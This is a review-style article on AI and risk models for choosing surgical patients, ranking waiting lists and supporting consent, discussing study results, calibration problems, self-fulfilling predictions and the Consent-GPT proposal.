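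*Minimising population health loss in times of scarce surgical capacity* (van Alphen, van Hof and colleagues, 2022), a Dutch study, ranked 28 common operations by how much healthy life patients lose for each month they wait. It measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The loss ranged from 0.006 DALYs a month for removal of half the thyroid gland to 0.054 for a pacemaker. This kind of ranking suits places where everyone on the list will eventually have surgery, but benefit per hour is a better guide where many patients never will.

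These estimates are rough. Panels of doctors supplied the quality-of-life figures for all 28 operations, and expert opinion supplied the survival figures for 13 of them. In its 2026 model, the team assumed that patients receive another treatment while they wait, and estimated that delaying a pacemaker results in 0.13 DALYs a month. That is more than twice the earlier estimate, even though the earlier model included no treatment during the wait. The difference probably comes from the inputs, and it is large enough to move an operation several places up or down a list.

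Ranking by total benefit also involves a value judgement, and both Dutch models are explicitly utilitarian. A year of healthy life counts equally whoever gains it, so patients get no extra weight for being badly off already or for having waited longest. Younger patients tend to rank higher because they have more years to gain.

Many people would not prioritise patients by health gain alone. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) asked 25 Dutch citizens to think aloud while choosing between patients with breast cancer, deafness or a worn knee. The participants cared about health gains, but also about severity and helping the worse off. The sample was small and mostly highly educated. The disagreement seems to concern fairness more than how bad each condition is, because *Surgical prioritization based on decision model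 outcomes* found that replacing doctors' quality-of-life ratings with citizens' ratings barely changed the order of operations.

Helping the worst off and maximising total benefit sometimes lead to the same choice. In *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers*, patients with the worst hip problems gained 0.69 on the quality-of-life scale from a hip replacement, while those with the mildest gained 0.16. Cutting the wait by 22 days for the worst group and lengthening it by 26 days for the mildest would add 183 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without any extra operations. That is only 1.9% of the QALYs that all the hip replacements produce in their first year, so better ranking cannot replace more surgery.

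When the two aims conflict, a hospital that adopts a ranking also adopts the judgement about fairness built into it, even if the software shows only a score.

### Patients missing from the records

A hospital can't calculate the benefit of surgery without knowing what happens to similar patients who don't have it. Most surgical datasets leave those patients out. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Its developers used data only from patients who had the surgery, yet others have suggested using it to decide whether to operate. The same problem affects models for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In a review of 58 such models, all used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although 11 were mainly intended to help doctors decide who should receive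 it.

Adding untreated patients doesn't solve the problem by itself, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model that gives a woman taking blood-pressure tablets an 11% chance of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes only the entry for tablets, the predicted risk falls to 8%. Stopping the tablets would not protect her. The prediction is higher with tablets because doctors had prescribed them to people already at higher risk, and the model did not include everything that had worried the doctors. In surgery the bias may often run the other way, because surgeons tend to choose fitter patients. A simple comparison with everyone else would then make operations look more beneficial than they are.

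A risk model can mislead if it leaves out the treatment patients received. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care and they had done well. A hospital that relied on the model to send them home would have taken away the care that had kept their risk low.

Surgeons can turn down a large share of patients. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* describes a hospital where 100 patients, 32% of those who might have had an emergency laparotomy, did not have one. Of these, 63 died within 30 days. In a Danish hospital the proportion without surgery was 8.3%, which suggests that hospitals differ in whom they count or whom they refuse. The main documented reason for not operating in the first hospital was that the patient was not fit enough, and *The false dichotomy of surgical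 futility in the emergency laparotomy setting* adds that the survivors had better kidney function and blood results on arrival. Some of the 63 might have lived with an operation, but these figures don't show how many. Surgical audits have traditionally excluded such patients, so audit data used to train a model contain no evidence about whether surgeons were right to refuse them.

The appendicectomy study also leaves out patients whom a surgeon examined and sent home, because everyone in it had surgery. Males and colleagues therefore recommend their model only for reconsidering patients whom a surgeon has already chosen for an operation. A clinic without a surgeon could not use the model to sort everyone who arrives with abdominal pain.

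van Geloven and colleagues propose "predictions under interventions", meaning a separate estimate of the patient's risk under each option. A randomised trial provides the data for this most directly. With ordinary hospital records, researchers have to adjust for whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. That is difficult when a surgeon refused to operate because the patient looked frail and never wrote it down.

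### Records from richer hospitals

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still get the size of their risks wrong. The AUC measures only the ranking. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4%. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, often worsens when a model is used in new hospitals.

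*Australasian ACPGBI risk prediction model for 30‐day mortality after colorectal cancer surgery* tested two British models on patients from six Australian hospitals. Both had an AUC of 0.88 but predicted about five times as many deaths as occurred. SORT, another British model, was accurate in four Swedish hospitals. In New Zealand it greatly overestimated the risk of death, and researchers there had to add new predictors and recalibrate it, according to *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*.

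These models were moved between rich countries. Models used in poorer countries are more likely to underestimate risk. *Prehabilitation program for African sub-Saharan surgical patients is an unmet need* summarises a study of 11,193 patients in 25 African countries. They were younger than surgical patients elsewhere and had a lower risk profile, but their death rate was twice the global average. A model built in a rich country could predict a low risk from their youth and good general health, without accounting for late arrival at hospital or the lack of intensive care.

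In one Ethiopian hospital, 19.7% of patients died after emergency laparotomy, according to *Perioperative mortality rate and its predictors after emergency laparatomy*, and half had been ill for three days or more. *Quantitative futility in emergency laparotomy* gives a 30-day death rate of 10.2% in the UK's national audit. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted deaths over different periods and included different patients. *Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis* tested prediction more directly. All three scores it examined underestimated deaths among patients having surgery for infected heart valves in a Latin American setting with limited resources.

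If a model overestimates operative risk, a hospital may refuse patients who would do well. If it underestimates the risk, surgeons may operate on people who would have been better off without surgery and who consented based on a wrong estimate. Prognosis without surgery also differs between countries. Where other treatments are unavailable, an operation may be riskier than in a rich hospital and still bring a larger benefit, so correcting the estimate of operative risk alone isn't enough.

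Hospitals can recalibrate a model against their own results only if they have recorded enough deaths. *Predicting the Unpredictable* describes GO SOAR, a calculator for gynaecological cancer surgery, as validated for both rich and poor settings. The internal tests for predicting death used 1,811 patients, of whom only 24 died. A standard regression model scored an AUC of 0.70, with a margin of error from 0.39 to 0.93, a range that includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

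### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same disease, 70 would die without surgery and 40 would die with it. A model trained on similar patients who had no operation predicts 70 deaths. If the hospital concludes that these patients are too ill to benefit and withholds surgery, 70 die. An audit comparing predicted with actual deaths would find no error, although surgery would have saved 30 people. If the hospital had operated on all 100 instead, 40 would have died, and the same audit would have found that the model overestimated deaths by 30.

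van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and then decides to reserve it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom it was helping most. Their survival gets worse, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC rises.

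The same thing can happen in surgery. Add to the 100 patients above another 100 with milder disease, of whom 20 die after an operation. If the hospital operates on everyone, 60 of the 200 die, and a model that labels the sicker patients "high risk" has an AUC of 0.62. If the hospital stops operating on the sicker patients, 90 die and the AUC rises to 0.75.

When a hospital uses a model to reserve surgery for patients with a good outlook, a rise in the model's AUC alone doesn't show whether this has helped or harmed patients. If the hospital used to operate on everyone, the rise means that the patients now excluded are doing worse. If nobody in the district had surgery before, it means that the newly treated patients are doing better.

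Calibration is not a reliable safeguard. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions match patients' outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has done no good, because it either left treatment decisions unchanged or changed them only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference. If a model is useful, some of its predictions should turn out wrong, because the patients it identifies get better care and do better than predicted.

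The proofs cover a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Surgeons' past decisions are usually less uniform, so an auditor can't apply the results mechanically. But the team's simulations produced harmful, self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects were not unusually large.

Such mistakes can also last a long time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, no new data will show whether better machines could now save them. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe the same problem in coma care. When doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome,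 the patient's death hides any error in the prediction.

In surgery, a hospital would have to find out whether patients do better when clinicians can use its model, as well as whether the model is accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not. Researchers then compare outcomes for all the patients of both groups of clinicians, including patients who never had an operation.

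## How AI selection compares with surgeons' decisions

Few studies of AI in patient selection have been randomised trials. Most researchers give an AI system the records of past patients and compare its answers with a reference standard, the judgement or outcome that counts as correct. The reference standard is nearly always what doctors decided. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of suitable patients the system selects, and specificity, the share of unsuitable patients it excludes.

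The harm from a wrong answer depends on how much a hospital has delegated to the software. If software searches old records for overlooked patients while doctors keep referring as before, it can only add patients to a surgeon's list, whereas software that decides on treatment can also remove them.

### Finding overlooked candidates

Surgeons can sometimes stop epileptic seizures by removing the part of the brain where they start. Doctors should consider surgery once two suitable drugs have failed, but the average delay before referral is more than 13 years, according to Fennig, Amir and colleagues (2026) in *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models*. They gave six LLMs from OpenAI and Google the Hebrew notes of 94 patients at a specialist epilepsy clinic in Israel. None of the models had special training for the task. Each model judged whether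 the seizures started in one part of the brain, whether drugs had failed, whether anything ruled out surgery and whether the patient had already had surgery. Two neurologists answered the same questions from the same notes, and discussed doubtful cases with the head of the service.

GPT-5 mini did best, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96. The larger GPT-5 had a sensitivity of only 0.77. A vote among the six models identified every suitable patient, with a specificity of 0.96. These results rest on small numbers. The sensitivities are consistent with a total of 22 suitable patients, of whom GPT-5 mini would have missed one and GPT-5 five.

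The neurologists counted 29 patients who met the criteria for surgery, and the notes for 13 of them contained no sign that anyone had considered it. Seven of the other 16 had already had an operation, which probably explains why the scores fit 22 patients and not 29. The neurologists established that the 13 had been overlooked, but the models' vote would have found them too.

Meeting the criteria only means that a patient deserves a full evaluation, with brain scans and video recordings of seizures. Some patients would be unsuitable for surgery, and surgery doesn't always work. Four of the seven patients who had already had surgery were still having seizures at their last visit.

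The models also benefited from notes written by epilepsy specialists. Fennig and colleagues excluded six patients whose notes lacked enough detail, and they told the models to answer "not eligible" if the notes didn't establish that drugs had failed. In a clinic with sketchy records, that rule would mean rejecting patients because information was missing, so those who had received the least care would be the most likely to be overlooked again.

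### Sorting patients already booked for surgery

At Stanford's hospital in Palo Alto, an LLM tool called SCM Navigator (short for "surgical co-management") screens patients already scheduled for surgery. It looks for those whose care the surgeon should share with a hospitalist, a physician who specialises in inpatient care. These are mostly people with another illness, such as heart failure or diabetes, that could cause complications after surgery. The tool doesn't decide who has an operation, but unlike the other LLMs in this section, it has been used for current patients in routine care.

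*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The day before surgery, software collects the anaesthetist's assessment and the patient's list of medicines. OpenAI's o3-mini model checks them against 16 criteria, such as a previous stroke or kidney disease, and answers yes, maybe or no with a short explanation. Fixed rules exclude patients whom the hospitalists don't cover, including those going home the same day. A hospitalist then sees the answers and decides.

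During development, two physicians and a medical student reviewed 232 past cases and agreed on which patients had been eligible. The physicians on duty at the time had identified 55% of the eligible patients, while o3-mini identified 91%. The comparison probably overstates o3-mini's advantage, because the team refined the model's instructions during the same phase of work and the physicians on duty may not have applied the reviewers' criteria.

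Between September 2025 and February 2026, SCM Navigator sorted 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 (26%), nearly all with a definite yes. Physicians recorded their own decision in only 1,077 cases (17%). In those cases, the tool had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.74. Physicians accepted 63% of its yeses and 23% of its maybes, and overruled 3% of its noes.

Those 1,077 cases were not a random sample. Physicians responded to 30% of the tool's yeses and 34% of its maybes, but only 13% of its noes, which is where any missed patients would be. If they had judged the remaining cases in each group the same way, the tool would have missed about 150 of some 1,080 eligible patients. Its sensitivity would then be about 0.86, and its specificity would be higher than reported, at about 0.87. Physicians also saw the tool's answer before recording their own, so some of the agreement may be deference.

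Wang and colleagues reviewed charts to find out why physicians and the LLM tool had disagreed. In 19 cases, physicians had selected the patient but the tool had not. The tool had misread the chart in two of these, the written criteria had gaps in seven (they did not mention drug misuse, for example), and physicians had made slips in six, such as clicking the wrong button. The team also examined 30 patients whom the tool had flagged but physicians had turned down as not complex enough. Fifteen of them later received shared care anyway, and the physician had overlooked a qualifying condition in six of these. Of the 15 who never received it, six clearly met the criteria.

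The hospital recorded no patient safety events linked to the tool in six months, but Wang and colleagues did not compare complications with and without it. Missing a patient is also less serious for SCM Navigator than it would be in selection for surgery, because the patient still has the operation and can see a hospitalist afterwards if something goes wrong. If a tool with the same sensitivity sorted referrals to a surgeon, some of the patients it missed might never have an operation.

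### Deciding on treatment

When researchers ask an LLM whether a patient should have surgery, results range from near-complete agreement with doctors to worse than chance. Much of this variation comes from which patients the researchers choose and how they word the question.

In spinal cord stimulation, a surgeon or pain specialist implants a device that sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain. Lo Bianco, Therond and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Processing and Intelligent Navigation for Evaluation (SPINE)*, compared GPT-4 with a team of two pain physicians, a psychologist and a nurse at a Sicilian hospital. The team had recommended the treatment for 91.4% of the 93 patients it assessed. Given a summary of each case, GPT-4 recommended it for 46.2%, advised against it for 26.9% and answered "maybe" for the rest. A rule-based tool built from European expert guidance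 recommended it for 54.8%.

GPT-4 agreed outright with the team on 55% of patients. A program that said yes to everybody would have agreed on 91%, without looking at a single record. To allow for this, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the program that always recommends the device gets 0. GPT-4 scored 0.29 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for a "maybe". It recommended the device for none of the eight patients the team had turned down, but advised against it for 17 the team had accepted.

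That could mean GPT-4 selected too few patients or that the team selected too many. Lo Bianco and colleagues write that GPT-4 missed people who ultimately benefited, but they did not analyse outcomes. The hospital had collected pain scores for up to two years after implantation. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

Newer models do better when they get enough information. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 26 patients at a Chinese hospital who had hip impingement, in which the bones of the joint rub against each other. Half had received surgery. With only the radiology report, GPT-5 matched the actual treatment in 54% of cases. With the medical record as well, it matched 88% (23 of 26, kappa 0.77), compared with 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58% for DeepSeek-R1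 and 42% for Grok-4. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error around GPT-5's 88% runs from about 70% to 98%. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* (Salman, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain in a similar test on slipped discs. GPT-5 was right in 75% of cases from the radiology report and in 85% with an added summary of the patient's clinical details.

Agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the possible answers. *Spine triage and LLMs*, in Becker's Spine Review, describes a test by Salman and colleagues of ChatGPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90 spine cases that the researchers wrote up from published case reports. The two models' kappas against the experts' answers were 0.415 and 0.587 on whether to operate, but 0.146 and 0.245 on which of ten types of treatment to choose. Journals tend to publish case reports of unusual patients, so ordinary referrals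 might be easier.

A model can look better than it is when it only has to choose between broad treatment plans. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, compared ChatGPT-5.2 with the specialists who plan treatment for pancreatic cancer at one hospital in Sichuan. The model chose the same plan as the specialists, out of five broad options, for 119 of 125 patients (95.2%). But the stage of the cancer largely determines the plan. Surgeons don't normally try to remove a pancreatic cancer that has spread to other organs, and the model agreed with the team on all 22 such patients. Four of the six disagreements were about the 36 patients whose tumours surgeons could remove, for whom the plan depends more on age, other illnesses and the risk of the operation.

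Liu and colleagues did not test a simple decision tree on the same patients, so nobody knows how much the LLM added. They also excluded 144 of the 269 cases the specialists had discussed because the records were incomplete. The excluded cases may include the hardest patients.

Surgeons treating bowel cancer face the harder question of whether to remove more or less than the guideline recommends. In *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?*, Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026) put this question to seven open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. Surgeons at two hospitals had departed from the guideline for 44 of 109 patients. Under a basic prompt, the models matched the surgeons' decisions in 64% to 76% of cases, while a program that always followed the guideline would have matched 60%. For the 44 patients, the models named the surgeons'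 change in only 14% to 32% of cases.

Letting a model reason at length before answering did not improve agreement. A prompt explaining how surgeons think through the problem helped the three weakest models but made the two strongest worse.

One of the seven models, GPT-OSS, gave a different answer for 20 of the 109 patients when the researchers ran it again with the same settings. At least one of the two answers for each of these patients must have differed from the surgeons' decision. A hospital that ran the model only once would not know which patients were affected. Fennig and colleagues dealt with this by running every record three times and taking the majority answer. This takes little extra computing, but it only removes random variation and does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

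Researchers have tested more recent models mainly on related tasks. *Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models* (Işık, Baklacı and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Pro 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 on the records of 121 people who had all had ear surgery, so it addresses how to plan an operation rather than who needs one.

### Ranking a waiting list

Hospitals can also use software to rank patients whom surgeons have already accepted for surgery. In Chile, 412,834 people were waiting in June 2026 for operations with no legal deadline, and the median wait was 277 days, according to El Mostrador's *Desarrollan plataforma con inteligencia artificial para apoyar la priorización de cirugías*. Researchers at the Universidad Católica del Maule built a ranking platform called PRIMED with staff at a public hospital in Santiago, starting with its ear, nose and throat unit. They formally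 handed it over in August 2026.

PRIMED combines 20 clinical, psychological and social facts about each patient. The team's review of earlier research had identified pain, severity, other illnesses and difficulty working or studying as relevant. The hospital's specialists agreed on the criteria, and the researchers turned their judgements into a mathematical model. The platform updates its ranking every day as waiting times grow, and a new examination can move a patient up or down. Clinicians still decide who has surgery, and must also consider which theatres and staff are free.

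In a computer simulation covering 52 weeks, the average wait was 91 days under this kind of changing priority, 130 days under fixed priorities and 157 days when patients had surgery in order of arrival. Changing the order alone can't produce these differences if all operations take equally long and the count includes everyone, because each patient who moves up pushes another down. The average can fall if the hospital does short operations first, or if the count leaves out people still waiting at the end of the year. A good ranking shortens the wait for the patients who would suffer most from delay, which an average doesn't measure.

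El Mostrador reports no results from real patients. Comparing PRIMED's order with the order surgeons would choose would be of limited use. The researchers built the model from specialists' opinions, so close agreement would mainly show that they had copied those opinions faithfully.

### When the surgeon may be wrong

The same difficulty affects all the comparisons above, because their reference standards are human judgements.

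| Study | What counted as the right answer | What a disagreement could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fennig and colleagues | Neurologists' reading of the same notes | The neurologists misread the notes |
| Wang and colleagues, in routine use | The decision of a physician who had seen the tool's answer | The physician overlooked an illness |
| Lo Bianco and colleagues | A specialist team's recommendation | The team was too ready to implant the device |
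| Fan and colleagues | The treatment the patient received | The patient refused surgery or couldn't afford it |
| Liu and colleagues | A specialist team's recommendation | Both plans were reasonable |
| Yanagita and colleagues | The surgeons' decision, worked out from records of the operation | The records did not reflect the surgeons' reasoning |

Surgeons often disagree with one another, and sometimes judge the same case differently a second time. *AI versus the spinal surgeons in the management of controversial spinal surgery* asked surgeons about the same difficult cases on two occasions. Agreement between each surgeon's two sets of answers ranged from a kappa of 0.535 to 1.00. ChatGPT-4's agreement with the surgeons' second answers was low, with a kappa of 0.27, but even a perfect adviser could not consistently match surgeons who changed their answers. Becker's Spine Review's *AI comparable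 to experts when determining candidacy for spinal surgery* describes an earlier model that estimated how strongly to recommend surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. Its typical error against the reference recommendation was 0.096, compared with 0.194 for individual physicians.

A better AI system can score lower on agreement with surgeons. If a surgeon makes the right choice for 85% of patients and an AI system does so for 95%, with unrelated mistakes, they will agree on only about 82% of patients. A system that is right for 85% and makes exactly the same mistakes as the surgeon would score 100%. If surgeons have been performing an operation that doesn't help, such as the shoulder decompression described earlier, a model that recommends it for the same patients would also score 100%.

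SCM Navigator's results show how much the choice of standard can matter. If, during development, the Stanford team had judged the LLM against the decisions of the physicians on duty, every eligible patient whom the physicians missed and the LLM found would have counted as an LLM error. When the team later switched to individual physicians' decisions as the standard, specificity fell from at least 0.95 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to incomplete criteria and differences between physicians, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the LLM got worse at reading charts.

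Having several experts review each case against written criteria, without seeing the AI's answer, would remove some of these problems, because it catches slips and reduces the influence of any one doctor's habits. But it would still test only whether patients meet the criteria, not whether they would do better with surgery. Even when the experts all agree, they can be wrong about the effect of surgery.

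Every patient in the treatment studies had also reached a hospital, and most had a detailed record. None of these studies compared an LLM with the nurse or general doctor who would otherwise decide in a place without surgeons. An LLM that performs worse than a specialist team might still make better decisions than that nurse or doctor, or it might do badly with the shorter records kept in such places.

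### Measuring benefit to patients

At least two randomised trials have tested whether software that looks for overlooked surgical candidates changes their care. Fennig and colleagues cite one from children's epilepsy clinics, which began in 2017, before LLMs were in use. A machine-learning system read the notes of 4,858 children and identified 284 who might benefit from surgery. These children were randomly assigned to have their doctor receive an alert or not. Doctors referred 9.8% of the alert group for a surgical evaluation, compared with 3.1% of the other group. Nine children in the alert group (4.4%) had surgery, compared with none in the other group. The numbers are small, and the margin of error around the rise in referrals just includes no effect. The trial's main measure was referral, so it doesn't show whether more children became free of seizures.

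A larger trial comes from cardiology. Many people with severely narrowed or leaking heart valves never get a repair or replacement, often because the doctor who ordered their heart scan does not refer them on. In the ALERT trial, software searched for such patients and sent their doctors a message with recommendations for care. Batchelor, Lindman and Coylewright's *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 765 clinicians at 35 US hospitals to receive these alerts or to work as usual. Cardiac Interventions Today's *ALERT study of integrated EHR platform addresses health disparities* (2026) reports that Tempus AI, which made the AI platform behind the alerts, funded the trial with the device maker Medtronic.

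Within 90 days, 13.4% of patients in the alert group had a valve procedure, compared with 9.6% in the other group. In the alert group, 22.7% saw a specialist heart team, compared with 17.9% in the other group. The main measure was a "win ratio", which compares pairs of patients, one from each group. The patient who had a valve procedure sooner wins or, if that doesn't separate the pair, the one who saw the heart team sooner. A procedure therefore counts as a success whether or not it helps the patient. Patients in the alert group won 1.27 times as often as they lost.

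The death rate was higher in the alert group. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports 43 deaths in that group, which had 1,137 scans, and 18 in the other, which had 879. That is about 38 deaths per 1,000 scans against 20. The trial was not designed to compare deaths, and the alert group may have included sicker patients. The 90-day follow-up was long enough to record deaths caused by a procedure but too short to show most of the years of life that a new valve can add. The figures don't establish that the alerts did harm, but they do mean that nobody can infer a benefit from the extra procedures alone.

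Simpler heart-valve alerts have been tested in a longer trial than ALERT. Mass General Brigham's *Notifications improve treatment for valvular heart disease* (2025) describes 940 patients with probable severe narrowing of the aortic valve, whose doctors were randomly assigned to receive either an electronic message within a week of the scan or no message. *Electronic Provider Notification to Facilitate the Recognition and Management of Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng, 2025) reports that the messages increased valve replacement over the following year. The hospital group suggests they may also improve survival. Neither account describes the messages as AI, so a trial of AI selection should compare it with a plain reminder.

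No LLM in the studies above has been tested this way. Salman and colleagues searched the spine literature up to May 2026 and found no triage evidence linked to patient outcomes. In emergency departments, where researchers have studied AI triage for longer, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) likewise conclude that good prediction scores don't establish better outcomes.

The cluster randomised trial described earlier, which follows all the patients of clinicians with and without the software, could measure benefit by comparing survival, complications, symptoms and quality of life a year or more after referral. Counting operations would not be enough, because good selection sometimes means fewer of them. The researchers would also have to keep the same version of the model throughout, which Liu and colleagues could not do because they used ChatGPT through its ordinary chat interface.

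Such a trial would have to be large because most patients would get the same treatment in both groups. Researchers could save effort by getting the surgeon's and the software's recommendations for every patient and randomising only those on whom they disagree. This would be ethical only if clinicians considered both options reasonable and the patient consented. If the surgeon and the software disagreed as often as GPT-4 and the Sicilian pain team contradicted each other outright, researchers would have to assess about 1,100 patients to find 200 for the trial. At the rate in the pancreatic cancer study, they would have to assess about 4,200. The surgeon would have turned down some of the 200, and half of those patients would have the operation, providing the evidence about refused patients that surgical records lack.

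## Whether software can counsel patients and obtain valid consent

A surgeon counselling a patient about an operation explains the options, finds out what the patient values, usually makes a recommendation, and receives the patient's authorisation. An LLM can hold a conversation that includes all four acts. But each act requires something different, and being good at explaining hernias doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a patient is agreeing freely.

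### Four acts in one conversation

LLMs are best at informing patients. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that LLMs answered patients' questions accurately, but in difficult language. In one comparison, the most readable model wrote at a US tenth- or eleventh-grade reading level, although guidance recommends eighth grade. Asking for simpler wording helps, but content can be lost. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 to simplify its answers on ear, nose and throat topics, the text became 44% more readable but scored 12% lower for quality. Newer models may well write more simply, but someone still has to check that the simplified text includes the important risks.

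An LLM can also invent a risk figure. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues advise in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) that an LLM explaining a patient's risk should repeat the figure from a validated risk model, state the period that figure covers, and never produce a figure of its own.

Some patients already use LLMs without waiting for a hospital to provide one. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes people who consult LLMs before, during and after medical appointments, including one whose LLM compared three surgical options. A hospital that offers no software may therefore leave patients to choose their own.

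Finding out what a patient values is harder, partly because medical records seldom contain the answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an automated search of 98,759 notes written by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators. Only 69 notes met the search's threshold for describing a decision that depended on the patient's preferences. The search probably missed many, but software that only reads records will usually have to guess what a patient values.

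An LLM can ask patients what they value instead of inferring it from demographic data. Koliou and colleagues warn against such inferences, which would include assuming that an 80-year-old cares more about comfort than survival. If a man with a mild hernia says he wants to stay active, an LLM could ask whether he means lifting his grandchildren this summer or avoiding groin pain for the next ten years, because the two answers may point to different choices.

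A recommendation combines the treatment effect with those values. LLMs' agreement with doctors varies widely, as the comparisons above show, and untidy records reduce it. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* tested several models on 80 patients due to have a heart valve replaced, either surgically or through a catheter. The best kappa against the specialist team was 0.22 when the models were given the original medical reports, and 0.63 when they were given summaries written by people, along with guideline text. The models are now old, but hospitals still keep the same kind of reports.

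An app can record a patient's signature authorising surgery as easily as paper can, but *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that an AI system is not a moral agent and so can't take over a clinician's responsibility. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, on AI in colorectal surgery, accepts that AI agents could hold a complete consent conversation but says surgeons cannot delegate their duty to AI.

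Neither point rules out using software in the consent process. The patient gives permission to the surgeon who will operate, and a letter can convey that permission even though it is not a moral agent. The surgeon needs good reason to believe that the permission is valid.

### What makes consent valid

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual conditions for valid consent. The patient must have the capacity to make the decision, receive and understand the relevant information, choose voluntarily, and be able to communicate the choice.

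| Condition | Can software supply it? | Can software check it? | How can software support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | No | Only by flagging possible problems | Short sessions, repetition, the patient's own language |
| Disclosure | Yes, if the content is accurate and fits the patient | Largely, by comparing the transcript with an approved list | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Understanding | No | Partly, by asking the patient to explain the choice | Simpler wording and unlimited time |
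| Voluntariness | No | Barely, because it can't tell who else is in the room | Time to think, and a conversation without a doctor waiting |

The best evidence on capacity comes from a legal question other than consent to surgery. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (2026), Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues gave three LLMs the cases of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the same legal category as a board of three specialists in 86.3% of cases. Always choosing the most common of the five categories would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases.

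Forensic specialists had written the case summaries, which included psychiatric and neurological examination findings, so the models were interpreting an assessment that people had already carried out. The boards were also advising on guardianship, which covers a person's affairs in general. Someone who can't manage money may still be able to decide whether to have a hernia repaired.

Understanding is easier to test, though many clinicians make little effort to test it. *Scaffolding informed consent* (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024) describes experiments in which people thought they understood everyday mechanisms until asked to explain one. One interpretation is that people count other people's knowledge as their own, so a patient may claim to understand an operation because the surgeon does.

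The remedy is teach-back, in which the patient explains the operation and its alternatives in their own words. An LLM can spend as long as needed on this and go back over whatever the patient got wrong. But as Koliou and colleagues point out, a completed teach-back doesn't establish capacity or voluntariness. For example, a frightened patient can accurately describe an operation she doesn't want.

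### The Consent-GPT proposal

Before many operations, the surgeon and patient discuss the options and agree in principle on surgery. A second conversation, called procedural consent, covers the details and ends with a signature. Surgeons often delegate this conversation to a junior doctor. In *Consent-GPT* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2023), Allen, Earp and colleagues proposed delegating it to an LLM.

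In the paper's hypothetical case, a woman called Jane has chosen tubal ligation, a permanent form of contraception. In the weeks before surgery, she can question an app whenever she likes. If the app can't resolve a concern, it refers the concern to her doctor, who also receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day of surgery.

Allen and colleagues argue that surgeons may delegate procedural consent, that junior doctors often handle it badly, that an LLM could handle it at least as well, and that the surgeon would remain responsible and check the result. They conclude that an LLM would probably be better wherever delegation to a junior doctor is acceptable. If evidence confirmed this, they add, doctors might even have a duty to prefer the LLM.

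Some courts don't let surgeons delegate disclosure. Where the law allows it, permission to delegate to a doctor doesn't automatically extend to software. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects a delegate to recognise when to ask a senior colleague for help. Allen and colleagues accept that an LLM can't assess its own abilities or bear responsibility as a human delegate can.

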